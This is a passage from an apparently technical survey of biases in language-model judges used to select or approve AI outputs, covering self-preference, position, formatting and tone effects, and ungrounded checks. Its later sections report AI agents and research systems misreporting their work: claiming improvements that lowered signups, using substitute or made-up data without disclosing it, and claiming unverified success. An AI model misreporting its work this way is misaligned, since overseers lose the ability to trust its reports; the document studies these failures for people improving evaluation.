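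Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, made a similar comparison with eight recent models. Each model answered 620 questions that doctors had asked in their work, then ranked all eight answers to every question without seeing which model had written them. The table compares the average rank each model gave its own answers with the average rank the other seven gave them, where 1 is best.

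| Model | Rank from the other judges | Rank from itself | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 4.68 | 1.74 | 2.94 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 3.66 | 1.44 | 2.22 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 4.08 | 2.84 | 1.24 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.01 | 1.04 | 0.97 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 6.62 | 5.89 | 0.73 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.70 | 4.02 | 0.68 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 4.46 | 3.81 | 0.65 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 7.00 | 6.68 | 0.32 |

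Every model ranked its own answers higher than the other models did, by 1.22 places on average. Claude Opus 5 mostly deserved its high rankings of itself, since the other judges also put it near the top. But it ranked itself first almost every time, so its difference of 0.97 places was close to the largest possible given the others' rankings. Qwen 3.8 27B usually ranked itself near the bottom, but still slightly higher than the others did.

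A judge that disagrees with seven others may still be right, and the doctors have not finished their own review of the answers. Each model may write to the same standards it judges by, which would lead it to rate its own answers higher even if authorship had no effect on its judgment.

*Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) instead compared responses of roughly equal quality. Twenty models responded to 100 everyday requests, and GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored the responses out of 10. Two responses counted as equal if their average scores were within 0.25 of each other. Each of the twenty models then judged equal pairs that included its own response, and was counted as voting for itself only if it chose that response in both orders. The researchers calculated the bias as the rate of these self-votes minus the rate at which the same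 judge chose a designated response in equal pairs written by other models.

Eight models favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' answers, and three were close to neutral. LongCat-Flash-Chat chose its own answer in 74.1% of pairs, against a baseline of 43.4%, a bias of +30.7 points. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose its own answer in 19.3%, against a baseline of 42.2%, a bias of −22.9 points. A model could be good at telling good answers from bad and still be biased for or against its own.

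The pairs were probably less equal than the design assumes. The two scoring models differed by an average of 0.54 points in rating the same response, more than twice the margin for calling two responses equal. Human experts agreed with the classification of pairs as equal or unequal 79.8% of the time, on a sample chosen to be difficult. The baseline also cannot remove a judge's preference for its own writing style, because its pairs contain only other models' writing.

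### How much is bias and how much is difficulty

A judge's own wrong answers come from questions it found hard, and its verdicts on those questions may be little better than guesses. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, argue that earlier studies mistook much of this guessing for bias. They first measured how likely a judge was to choose its own wrong answer over a right one. They then replaced the judge's answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question, and measured again:

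Self-preference = P(judge chooses its own wrong answer) − P(judge chooses another model's wrong answer)

On competition mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B gave its own wrong answers an average vote probability of 54.1% and other models' wrong answers 34.1%, a self-preference of 20.0 points, though from only 20 questions. Llama-3.1-8B gave its own wrong answers 32.9% and other models' 37.6%, so it showed no self-preference. Chen and colleagues' figure of 86% for Qwen2.5-72B counts final verdicts, so it is not directly comparable with the 54.1%.

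Roytburg and colleagues applied this control to experiments from four earlier papers, using 16 models. Only 51% of the results remained statistically significant. On average, the control accounted for 89.6% of the self-preference that the original methods measured. The paper's abstract can be read as attributing the 89.6% to the results that survived, but the main text and conclusion show that it is the share explained by the control.

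When this test was applied to the summaries that started the debate, the result went against self-preference: GPT-4 was 18 to 23 points less likely to choose its own inferior summary than another model's inferior summary. However, GPT-5 was used to label which summaries were inferior, and its labels may not have been neutral because it is from the same model family as GPT-4.

The remaining effect was larger in bigger models. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice knowledge questions, it was 19.3 points for Qwen2.5-72B and 23.3 for Llama-3.3-70B. The results were similar when the comparison used only other models' answers with the same mistake, so the judge repeating its own mistake does not fully explain the effect.

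For a pipeline, the critique changes the explanation of the errors more than their effect. If a judge chooses a wrong answer 54% of the time, the output is wrong whether the cause is bias or difficulty. But in the Qwen example, 34 of the 54 points would remain even if the judge treated its own answers like other models' answers, and reducing them requires a more accurate judge.

### Two null results

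In *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision*, Guey and Bougault (2026) tested whether models resist corrections to their own writing. A model wrote a draft that broke a simple rule, such as "use only capital letters." The researchers then offered an edit that a program had confirmed would fix the problem without breaking another rule. The model that wrote the draft decided in the same conversation whether to accept the edit, and a model from a different family made the same decision in a new conversation.

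Across 85 drafts, the models that wrote them rejected 15.3% of the good edits, and other models rejected 20.4%. The difference was −5.1 points (uncertainty range −12.9 to +2.7), so the writers showed no detectable resistance to edits of their own drafts. When they did reject an edit, they nearly always named a specific fault. One complained that an edit included the required name but ruined a limerick's rhyme scheme.

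The comparison depends heavily on which outside model made the decision. Rejection rates ranged from 14% to 18% for the four author models, but from 9% to 44% for the outside models. An outside model that rejects many changes could hide an author model's tendency to keep its own draft. All four models were also much weaker than the best models of 2026. The researchers say they cannot rule out an effect smaller than about 13 points.

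*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) removed writing style from the test. Ten models each chose sets of 20 story elements from a fixed list of 200, then rated their own and each other's sets on a seven-point scale without being told which model had chosen them. Kimi K2.6 gave its own sets 4.88 on average and other models' sets 3.79, but nearly every other judge also rated Kimi's sets highly. After the analysis adjusted for set quality and judge strictness, and excluded two judges that barely distinguished between sets, the average self-preference was 0.003 points.

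The models' sets did differ in detectable ways, since a simple classifier identified which of the ten models had made a set 50.7% of the time, compared with 10% by chance. But the researchers had fixed the wording of every element, so this experiment provides little evidence about whether judges favour familiar prose.

### What would reconcile the findings

Much of the conflict arises because the studies define self-preference differently. Ansari and colleagues compare how different judges treat the same answer, so their measure includes any taste or misconception that a model applies both when writing and when judging. Roytburg and colleagues compare how one judge treats different answers. Their measure excludes whatever the judge would do with any equally bad answer, so it should usually be smaller.

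The tasks also differ in how much a judge's taste can affect its choice. Taste hardly matters when checking a rule about capital letters, but eight competent answers to a medical question can differ in emphasis, detail and caution. If judges mainly favour work that matches their own standards, we would expect both the null result on checkable edits and the large effect on medical answers.

A single experiment could distinguish between these explanations. One set of current models would judge their own answers, other models' answers containing the same mistakes, and versions of both paraphrased by a third model. Some tasks would have ground truth and others would not. If familiar style causes the bias, paraphrasing should remove most of it. If shared error causes it, judges should be just as lenient towards other models that make the same mistakes. If judges still favour their own paraphrased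 answers over other models' paraphrased answers with the same mistakes, the bias would be harder to explain without some form of recognition.

### When the work appears as the judge's own

The cause of self-attribution is clearer, because the researchers change only how they present the work. Khullar and colleagues had models write software patches and rate their correctness. In the baseline, the model rated the patch in a new conversation, where it was presented as a user's submission. In the other versions, the model rated the patch either in the same response as it wrote it or in its next turn.

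When a model rated patches in a new conversation, 99% of the time it scored a patch that passed its tests above one that failed. This fell to 92% when the model rated its own patch in the next turn, and to 89% when it did so in the same response. Ratings rose more for bad patches than for good ones, which made the model worse at telling them apart. In a separate test, comments planted in the repository led models to write insecure code. One approval step was five times more likely to pass such code when the patch was attributed to the model judging it.

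Testing a judge on a fixed set of examples can miss this problem. Accuracy stayed at 99% when the same formats presented patches from another model, so a developer who tested the judge that way would overestimate how well it performs in use. Giving models more room to reason did not consistently reduce the bias.

Simply telling the model that it wrote the patch had little effect, and ratings typically stayed within half a point on a ten-point scale. Chae and colleagues also found a fairly small effect. Labelling a set of story elements "your own selection" instead of attributing it to another language model raised its score by 0.43 points, about 7% of the range from 1 to 7. All ten judges scored sets higher under the first label. When they repeated the test with research proposals, the label raised overall scores by 0.2 points on a ten-point scale and lowered feasibility scores by 0.1.

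Telling a model which model it is can have a larger effect in other tasks. Lehr and colleagues asked GPT-4o to pair words such as "wonderful" or "terrible" with the names of AI models. When it wasn't told its identity, it favoured GPT over Gemini in 53% of its pairings, which is close to chance. Telling it that it was ChatGPT raised this to 94%, and telling it that it was Gemini cut it to 0.2%. These were word associations, not judgments of work, so they don't show how much stating an identity would bias a judge in a pipeline.

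### How preference passes to other models

In Li and colleagues' main experiment, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 and Llama 3.3 each answered the same 30,000 prompts. The researchers trained separate copies of two smaller models, which they call students, on each set of answers. The large models then compared the students' answers to new questions.

The preference leakage score compares the win rate a judge gives its own student with the average of the win rates both judges give that student. If GPT-4o gives its student a win rate of 62% and Gemini gives the same student 38%, the average is 50%. GPT-4o's figure is 12 points higher, which is 24% of the average. The final score is the mean of this percentage across the two judges, each rating its own student.

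| Pair of judges | Mistral students | Qwen students |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 | −0.1% | 1.7% |

The score measures only how much two judges' preferences differ. If both judges like the same features, they will agree about the students, and the score will be close to zero however strong that preference is. The near-zero scores for GPT-4o and Llama therefore do not show that these judges are neutral.

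Leakage was strongest in the smallest students, perhaps because they learn little from their teacher beyond repeated features such as formatting. It also grew with the share of training data that came from the teacher. A developer who trains a cheap generator on a strong model's answers and then uses that model as the judge creates the conditions for this bias.

### What the bias does inside a pipeline

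If every candidate comes from the judge's own model and the judge adds the same bonus to each, the bonuses cancel out and the same candidate still scores highest. None of these experiments tested that case directly, and there are two reasons to expect that the bonuses would not cancel out completely.

Many pipelines use a pass mark instead of a ranking, so a judge that is lenient towards its own work can accept more bad candidates. Suppose this leniency raises the true acceptance rate of the judge in the running example from 90% to 94% and its false acceptance rate from 20% to 30%. The precision ceiling then falls from 66% to 57% on the ordinary task and from 19% to 14% on the hard one.

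Candidates from the same model vary in how familiar they are to the judge. A judge that rewards familiar text would favour the most typical candidate over an unusual one. This helps when the model's usual approach is right, but it makes the judge less likely to select the rare correct answer that repeated sampling is meant to find.

When candidates come from several models, self-preference can determine which one wins. Suppose a judge compares its own model's answer with another model's, and exactly one is right. Without self-preference, the judge would pick the right answer 80% of the time. Self-preference raises that to 90% when its own model is right and lowers it to 65% when the other model is. The table shows how often the pipeline returns the right answer.

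| Pairs in which the judge's own model is right | Always use the better model | Judge without self-preference | Judge with self-preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 70% | 80% | 72.5% |
| 50% | 50% | 80% | 77.5% |
| 70% | 70% | 80% | 82.5% |

Self-preference removes three quarters of the gain from judging, relative to always using the better model, when the judge is the weaker generator. It helps slightly when the judge is the stronger generator, because favouring that model's answers is usually correct. This is a reason to make the strongest generator the judge, but its self-preference does harm on tasks where it fails and another model succeeds, and a mixed team is useful mainly on those tasks.

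The closest real measurement comes from Awuni and colleagues, who found that changing the make-up of the judging panel changed 18.5% of pairwise outcomes compared with a panel balanced across the four model families. Self-preference accounts for only part of this figure, because judges differ in other ways besides favouring models from their own family.

### What reduces it

Hiding the authors' names from the judge has no drawback, but it leaves most of the bias in place. The judges that Ansari and colleagues tested showed their full preference without seeing any names. On 200 questions that the researchers ran both ways, the average bias was 1.24 places without names and 1.15 with them. Putting the work in a new conversation does help, because it avoids the self-attribution that Khullar and colleagues measured. Anthropic's grader already does this. Asking the generator for a verdict in the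 original conversation needs less new computation, because the system can reuse what it has already computed, but the verdict is less reliable.

Structured scoring gives a judge less freedom to rely on an overall impression. Yang and colleagues had the judge choose the better of two answers separately for relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, and the answer that won on most of them won overall. This reduced self-preference by 31.5% on average. A reduction of that size would lower LongCat-Flash-Chat's bias from 30.7 points to about 21, still far above the 8 points that the researchers treat as the limit for an objective judge. A list of criteria alone may not help. In the medical study, the bias was 1.22 places with five scoring criteria and 1.26 without them, though the judges could ignore their own scores when ranking.

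Chen and colleagues found that longer reasoning before the verdict made judges less likely to choose their own wrong answers. When Roytburg and colleagues repeated the test with their control, the benefit was inconsistent, and self-preference in Qwen models often increased.

Barzdukas, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Mirror*, tried to remove the bias by changing the judge's internal activity. They computed a "steering vector" from the difference between its activity during biased and unbiased verdicts, then added that vector to its activity while it judged. In a second method, they learned the vector by optimisation. The judge, Llama 3.1 8B, compared its own news summaries with those of GPT-3.5. Three models from other families decided which summary was better.

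In three of the four versions, steering reversed 97% of the judge's wrong votes for itself. But these versions also reversed between 47% and 93% of its correct votes for itself, and between 20% and 50% of its correct votes for GPT-3.5. Some versions came close to reversing every vote the judge cast for itself, whether right or wrong. Warning the judge about self-preference in its prompt corrected none of its wrong votes for itself. Fine-tuning corrected 49% of them and reversed 11% of its correct votes for itself, which is a better tradeoff when most of the judge's votes for itself are correct.

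Using a judge from a different model family than the generator avoids the direct form of self-preference. In Awuni and colleagues' experiment, this would remove the 6.7-point advantage that judges gave models from their own family. If the candidates come from several families, however, any single judge is likely to be from the same family as some of them. The judge then needs to come from a family with no candidate in the pool, or a panel of judges needs to balance the families it includes. Ansari and colleagues recommend mixed panels but did not test one.

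Preference leakage makes it hard to verify that even an outside judge is independent of the generator. A generator from one company may have learned from another company's model, and most developers do not disclose enough about their training data for a user to find out. A more practical check is to have several unrelated judges score a sample of the same candidates and see whether the chosen judge consistently ranks one model's work higher than the others do.

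## What judges reward by mistake and what they cannot see

Besides ruling out self-preference, which concerns who wrote a candidate, premise 4 assumes that presentation doesn't sway the selector. A judge that has all the evidence it needs can still choose badly because it gives weight to the order of the answers or the tone of the prose. A judge can also choose badly because nothing it reads shows whether the work succeeded. Better judges have reduced some errors of the first kind, but they still can't use evidence they don't receive.

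### Order of presentation

*Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026) measured how much judges have changed since 2024. Seven language models compared pairs of answers, then compared them again after a change that should make no difference, such as swapping the order. Judges also change some verdicts at random, so the researchers sent the same prompt twice and subtracted the share of verdicts that changed. After this subtraction, swapping the order changed 37% of verdicts for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 21% for GPT-4o, the two judges from 2024. It changed at most 6% for each of the five judges from 2026, which included GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5.

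Decision models, which return probabilities instead of text, still react to the order of the answers. Jev did so in 8 of 100 cases, and the worst of the eight models tested did so in 24. Two of the eight are built on Qwen3.8-27B, which hardly reacts to order when used as an ordinary judge. Every prompt told the judge to ignore order, so the instruction alone is not enough.

Position bias also depends on the task. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) ran 21 judges on MT-Bench and measured how far the first answer's share of wins departed from one half. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the gap was only 0.041. But when the same model compared summaries in *BayesJudge* (2026), 908 of its verdicts depended on the order, and 794 of those favored whichever summary came second. The largest gap on MT-Bench was 0.192, for Qwen 3 8B, so one position won about 69% of the time. Qwen 3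 8B also repeated its verdicts almost perfectly, so asking it again in the same order would not have exposed the bias.

A judge with no overall preference for the first or second answer can still change its verdict when the order is swapped, because it may favour the first on some pairs and the second on others. In tests by Norman and colleagues, swapping the order changed the median judge's verdict on 9% of MT-Bench pairs and 17% of pairs from JudgeBench, a harder set with objectively correct answers. For summaries, *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) reports changed verdicts on 24% to 53% of pairs when judges had to choose one. Small judges warrant the most caution, since *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026) found the effect pronounced below 32 billion parameters on multiple-choice and multi-document tasks, and much weaker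 in frontier models and models that reason at length.

The order in which candidates are shown can determine whether a judge finds a flaw. In *Tampered ML* (2026), judges compared an original machine-learning research design with a copy containing a planted flaw, and often chose the original in only one of the two orders. In those cases, the more capable judges' explanations for the correct choice identified the flaw more than 86% of the time. They could find the flaw, but missed it or gave it too little weight when the designs were swapped.

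Order effects give the newest draft a steady advantage or disadvantage if the pipeline always lists it last. Shuffling the candidates turns these effects into noise.

### Length, formatting and tone

The evidence on length looks contradictory. Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between the difference in length within a pair and the judge's verdict, at most 0.011 for any judge. These values are oddly small, because chance alone would typically produce correlations of 0.01 to 0.02 with about 2,400 comparisons. The pairs also differed in quality, so the correlations don't isolate the effect of length.

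*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) varied the length and formatting of answers while keeping their content fixed. One set of 50 pairs compared an answer with a version about 2.8 times as long that elaborated but added no new facts. Another set compared plain prose with the same content in markdown, the notation for headings, bold text and bullet points. The table gives the share of verdicts for the longer or formatted answer minus the share for the other, so an unbiased judge would score 0.

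| Judge | Longer version | Markdown version |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.72 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.68 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.40 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.10 |

Norman and colleagues also used Llama and both Gemini models as judges, and the correlations they found suggested that length did not affect these models' judgments. Soumik's design is the better test of whether padding wins votes. Soumik's judges did respond to substance, however. When the shorter answer was a truncated copy of a complete one, all five chose the complete answer at least 88% of the time.

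Judges of 2026 penalise padding, whereas GPT-3.5 Turbo rewarded it. Lukassen and colleagues found that all five of the judges they tested rated the better answer less favourably when it was padded. This is still a bias, because a selector that penalises length will sometimes reject the more thorough candidate.

Formatting had the largest effect that Soumik measured. Every judge except GPT-4o chose markdown in 73% to 97% of the pairs, while two people who compared 30 of the pairs chose it only 57% of the time. This gap suggests that better readability doesn't fully explain the judges' preference, though the human sample is tiny and the judges date from 2024 and 2025. In a pipeline, the preference for markdown does the most harm when candidates come from several models that format their answers differently.

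Lukassen and colleagues tested tone with pairs of correct answers in which one was clearer. Rewriting the clearer answer in a cheerful, sad, angry or fearful tone reduced how often a typical decision model chose it from 99% to 42%. Ordinary judges from 2026 were also biased by tone, at least as much as those from 2024. Because both answers were correct, this does not show that tone makes judges accept wrong work. A furious explanation may also really be less clear than a calm one.

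Their test with invented citations shows how easily a bias can be mistaken for skill. A typical decision model chose the better answer 66% of the time when neither answer had a citation. This rose to 81% when the worse answer carried an invented citation and fell to 41% when the better one did. The judges were less likely to choose an answer that carried the citation, whether it was the better or the worse one. Distrusting an implausible source may be sensible, but a benchmark that attaches fake citations only to bad answers would count that distrust as accuracy.

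Most of these cues mainly flip verdicts that were already close. Among decision models, cues other than tone and citations flipped 30% of verdicts given with a probability below 0.6 and 3% of those given with a probability above 0.9. Tone, and a citation on the better answer, also flipped confident verdicts. Best-of-N is likely to produce many close calls, because its candidates are often attempts by one model at the same task.

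A panel of judges would not necessarily help either. The particular rewrite accounted for 90% of the variation in whether a change of tone flipped an ordinary judge's verdict. Some rewrites flipped almost every judge's verdict and others almost none, so the judges share these errors and a majority vote would preserve them.

*Don't Judge Code by Its Cover* (2025) found that judges rated code more favourably when it had longer variable names, appeals to authority or comments asserting that it was correct, and sometimes passed incorrect code as a result. The effect appeared in all five programming languages tested and persisted despite attempts to mitigate it. Running tests on the code avoids this bias, because variable names and comments don't change how a program behaves.

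### Which corrections work

Soumik compared several corrections on two benchmarks. For 400 pairs from MT-Bench, the reference was a human vote, which could be a tie. In each of 200 pairs from LLMBar, one answer is clearly better and the other is superficially appealing. The table shows agreement with the reference, averaged over the five judges.

| Correction | MT-Bench | LLMBar |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63.5% | 75.5% |
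| Judge in both orders, tie if they conflict | 65.6% | 69.4% |
| Score five criteria before the verdict | 64.5% | 74.1% |
| Reason step by step before the verdict | 65.7% | 80.1% |
| All three | 68.2% | 70.9% |

Having the judge reason before it decides was the only correction that helped on average on both benchmarks without an offsetting loss. Most of the benefit came from one judge, Claude Sonnet 4, which gained 7 points on MT-Bench and 13 on LLMBar. Its preference for markdown also fell from 0.68 to 0.49. Scoring by criteria made little difference on average and lowered Llama's score on LLMBar by 8 points. No correction reduced the preference for length in every judge.

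Judging each pair in both orders seems to lower accuracy on LLMBar, but the scoring exaggerates the drop. LLMBar has no ties, so every conflict between the two verdicts counts as an error, whereas a pipeline would still pick an answer. Suppose a judge is right in both orders on 70 pairs out of 100, wrong in both on 10, and contradicts itself on 20. Its accuracy is 70% if conflicts count as errors, but averages 80% if a coin flip settles them, as in the knockout of Guan and Du. Judging each pair once, in random order, also averages 80% and takes half as many calls.

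Order swapping therefore improves accuracy only if the pipeline makes good use of the pairs where the two verdicts conflict. It could run tests on those pairs, call a stronger judge or abstain. In the example, the judge is right on 87.5% of the pairs where its two verdicts agree. The results of *Tampered ML* suggest comparing the two explanations, since one of them often names a real flaw. With decision models, a pipeline can average the probabilities from the two orders, so that a strong preference in one outweighs a weak preference in the other. Lukassen and colleagues found that this changed accuracy by between −0.2 and +3.8 points.

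Order can still affect a judge that scores one candidate at a time, because the rubric lists its grades in some sequence. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) studies a remedy in which each grade appears equally often in each position. To keep formatting from influencing the judge, Soumik recommends converting all answers to one format before judging. Removing a cue is more reliable than asking a judge to ignore it, but a pipeline can safely remove only cues that carry no information about quality.

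### When the evidence is not in the text

All these corrections assume that a careful enough reader could reach the right verdict. But if good and bad work come with the same kinds of report equally often, any judge that reads only the report must accept both at the same rate. Then τ equals f, the likelihood ratio τ/f is 1, and the precision ceiling is p, the generator's own success rate. A more capable judge would not help, because the report contains nothing that separates right from wrong.

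A grounded check uses direct evidence, such as a test run, a database or a measurement, instead of the generator's account. *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (Park and Choi, 2026) describes a July 2026 experiment comparing grounded and ungrounded checks.

An AI agent edited a web application's signup pages to get more people to sign up. After each edit, a program simulated visitors and counted signups. The count depended on whether the page had a clear call to action, how large it was, how many steps signing up took and how long the text was. The agent could not reach this program, which the researchers verified at the start of every run. A rejected edit was rolled back, and an accepted one became the starting point for the next cycle.

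Only the evaluator differed between the three arrangements. In the first, the system accepted an edit if the agent said it was an improvement. In the second, a stronger model judged the edit after reading the agent's summary, the complete files, the exact changes and its own earlier verdicts. It was instructed to reject by default and warned that decorative additions can bloat a page. In the third, the system accepted an edit only if the simulated signups rose. Each arrangement ran three times for six cycles, for a total of 54 cycles.

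The agent claimed an improvement in all 54 cases, but in 56% of them signups stayed flat or fell. This share was the same in each arrangement, so all three evaluators were given work of equally mixed quality. The counts below are calculated from the published rates, and the signup figures are averages over three runs that started from 33.3.

| Evaluator | Edits accepted | Accepted edits with no gain | Real improvements accepted | Highest signups | Final signups |
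|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's own verdict | 18 of 18 | 10 (56%) | 8 of 8 | 95.0 | 76.7 |
| Strong judge reading text | 9 of 18 | 4 (44%) | 5 of 8 | 100.0 | 86.7 |
| Measured signups | 8 of 18 | 0 | 8 of 8 | 113.0 | 113.0 |

In one run where the agent judged its own edits, the first three removed needless steps and added a clear call to action, and signups rose from 33 to 104. The agent then added social proof, an email field on the landing page and a customer testimonial, all standard marketing advice. It logged all six edits as improvements, but each of the last three lowered signups, which ended at 91.

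The strong judge was more critical, but four of the nine edits it accepted (44%) were regressions. It approved a styled banner with a list of benefits as a clean change that would reduce friction, and signups fell by 23. It accepted five of the eight real improvements (τ = 0.63) and four of the other ten edits (f = 0.40), a likelihood ratio of about 1.6. That ratio is uncertain because there were only 18 edits. A judge that accepted nine of them at random would do at least as well about a third of the time.

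Park and Choi then ran a control task in which success could be judged from the files alone. The page needed a form, an email field, a submit button, exactly three steps and between 40 and 80 words of text. On this task the same judge made no errors, accepting every edit that met an additional requirement and rejecting the rest, so the gap between it and the grounded check disappeared. Half the edits accepted on the agent's own verdict still achieved nothing.

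Most of the grounded evaluator's benefit apparently came from refusing bad edits, not from teaching the agent which edits work. When the feedback contained only the verdict and left out how much each edit had changed signups, the final count averaged 110.0, close to the 113.0 with full numbers.

This was a pilot with one agent, one open-ended task, simulated visitors and three repetitions. The grounded check's perfect record is true by definition, because the measurement that decided acceptance also defined success. The size of the gap depends on the formula Park and Choi chose for their simulated visitors. They also changed which accepted edits they counted. Their draft plan counted only those with exactly zero effect, and by that count all three arrangements would have scored zero, because every bad edit the two ungrounded evaluators accepted did damage. They disclose the change and report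 both counts.

The control task made success visible to the judge, but it was also easier, since counting form fields is simpler than predicting what visitors will do. The judge's perfect score on it therefore does not prove that missing evidence caused all its errors on the main task. A judge that knew more about web design might have predicted some effects from the text, but probably not many. Companies test page changes on real visitors because experts predict their effects badly, and Park and Choi cite reports that around two-thirds of the ideas experts find plausible fail to improve the measure they target.

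A grounded check can also be too narrow. One edit removed the email verification step, and signups rose by 7. The judge sensibly objected that the edit would only add unverified accounts, but the experiment counted its rejection as a mistake. A pipeline could use a measurement to check whether the metric changed and a judge to look for gains that nobody would want. Real measurements are also slower and noisier than the simulated ones, so a rule that accepts any increase would let through some changes that only looked good by chance.

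Park and Choi had seen the same pattern in a real deployment, which they present as motivation, not proof. A consumer web service ran an autonomous loop for six weeks and accepted all 57 cycles it evaluated, because each had produced new analysis. Signups, payments and search indexing stayed at zero or flat throughout.

### Automated reviewers of research

Research pipelines have the same problem when a model reviews the finished paper. The AI Scientist, a system that generates ideas, runs experiments and writes them up, uses an automated reviewer to decide which of its papers to keep. The reviewer reads the generator's account of the experiments, and it cannot detect some faults from that account.

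Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, looked for such faults in The AI Scientist v2 and a similar system, Agent Laboratory. They invented a task, classifying strings of coloured shapes by a hidden rule, so that neither system could have been trained on it. They also reversed 20% or 30% of the test labels at random, which limits the expected accuracy of a legitimate method to about 80% or 70%.

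Neither The AI Scientist v2 nor Agent Laboratory trained on the test data. But in 5 of 20 runs, The AI Scientist v2 used only part of the supplied data or made up its own, and three of these runs reported 100% accuracy. Agent Laboratory did something similar in 2 of 20 runs. Neither of its two papers mentioned this, and some of The AI Scientist v2's papers also left it out. A reviewer who doesn't know about the reversed labels sees only an excellent result.

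Both systems also let test data influence which of their own experiments they selected, which makes the reported accuracy too optimistic. Luo and colleagues gave each system's internal scoring step five candidate experiments, then reassigned the test results so that the candidate with the best training and validation results had the worst test result, and so on down the list. Before the change, The AI Scientist v2 never picked the candidate with the worst training and validation results. Afterward, it picked that candidate 49% of the time. Agent Laboratory's rate rose from 1% to 10%. The finished paper presents the selected experiment but may not show how the system chose it.

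These failures do not require intent to deceive. The web-page agent reported the expected effects of its edits. The reason recorded in Agent Laboratory's logs for the substitute data was faster training or prototyping, but the paper left this out. The researchers also found no deliberate misuse of metrics. When the instructions listed one of two equally valid metrics first, Agent Laboratory used only that one in all 20 runs, regardless of which metric the noise in the data favoured. In a separate test with 20 benchmarks listed in random order, it chose the first four about 80% of the time. The order of a list can therefore affect a generator's choices as well as a judge's.

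The researchers measured how much a reviewer misses by having Gemini 2.5 Flash inspect projects for four kinds of fault. They used 200 projects for each kind, half of them faulty.

| What the auditor read | Accuracy | Sound projects passed (τ) | Faulty projects passed (f) | τ/f |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paper only | 51% | 56% | 53% | 1.05 |
| Paper, logs and code | 74% | 70% | 22% | 3.2 |

With the paper alone, the auditor was close to the case in which τ equals f and a verdict carries no information. The test partly favored access to the logs and code, because the researchers planted some faults by editing them, and such faults need not appear in the paper. But this access also raised accuracy for kinds of fault that the systems had shown by themselves, from 53.5% to 70% for selection on test results. A stronger auditor would probably make better use of the logs and code, but the paper alone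 would give it little more to work with.

Model reviewers also give the wrong weight to what they can see. According to the August 2026 survey by Ding and colleagues, audits have found that they inflate the scores of papers written by models, reward confident overclaiming and penalise statements that disclose risks. A paper that discloses using only part of the data might therefore score lower than one that omits this fact. *BadScientist* (Jiang, Feng and colleagues, 2025) found that model reviewers often flagged integrity problems in deliberately fabricated papers and still gave them passing scores.

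A judge can review the logs as well as the paper only if someone keeps and releases the logs. Ding and colleagues examined 24 research systems and found that 83% had released code, but only 38% had released the random seeds or execution records needed to reproduce a run. They also describe an audit in which a research agent claimed success on all eight of its tasks, although none had been verified. Nine of the 24 systems ran the whole cycle from hypothesis to result and back without a person. Seven of these closed the loop with a mechanical or executable check, and one only claimed to have closed it. Physical experiments had validated the loop only in the ninth, CAMEO, a materials-science system that predates language-model agents.

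## How searching for a high score finds the judge's mistakes

A judge that overrates markdown, or is never shown the logs, makes mistakes whichever candidates it reads. Premise 5 is that picking the top score does not seek out such mistakes.

### The winner's curse

When several companies bid for an oil field whose value nobody knows, the highest bid tends to come from the company that overestimated the value most. Economists call this the winner's curse, and it applies whenever someone picks the option with the highest noisy estimate.

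Suppose a judge's score is a candidate's true quality plus random noise, and that quality and noise each follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The highest-scoring of 16 candidates then has an average score of about 2.5, but an average true quality of only about 1.25. Half the variation in scores comes from noise, so on average half of any high score does too.

| Candidates | Winning score | Winner's true quality | Quality if the judge had no noise |
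|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1.46 | 0.73 | 1.03 |
| 16 | 2.50 | 1.25 | 1.77 |
| 64 | 3.31 | 1.66 | 2.34 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 3.24 |

As the search gets longer, the winning score overstates quality by a growing margin, and a team that tracked winning scores would see twice the real improvement. But quality also keeps rising, so an inflated winning score doesn't prove that a longer search did harm.

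### When more candidates make the output worse

For the output to get worse, the judge's errors have to be concentrated among the highest scores. Iyengar derived a formula for a system that always takes the top score. Sort the possible scores into levels, from lowest to highest. Let r_b be the share of candidates at level b, c_b the share that are at level b and also right, and R_b the share at level b or below. If the system breaks ties at random:

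Success with N candidates = sum over all levels of (R_b^N − R_(b−1)^N) × c_b/r_b

The term in brackets is the probability that the best score in the pool is at level b, and c_b/r_b is the share of candidates at that level that are correct. In a large pool some candidate almost always reaches the top level, so the probability of success approaches the precision of that level. The precision ceiling in a retry loop is an average over everything the judge accepts, and the top level's precision can be higher or lower than that average.

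Suppose the judge in the running example, which accepts 27 right and 14 wrong candidates out of every 100, also gives a few of them top marks:

| Judge's score | Right | Wrong | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejected | 3 | 56 | 5% |
| Accepted | 24 | 10 | 71% |
| Accepted with top marks | 3 | 4 | 43% |

Picking the highest-scoring candidate succeeds 30% of the time with one candidate and 58% with six, but only 52% with 16 and 43% with 64. Picking at random among the accepted candidates would have approached 66% with the same verdicts. The 7% of candidates with top marks hardly affect the judge's average accuracy, but when there are many candidates, the pick nearly always comes from this group.

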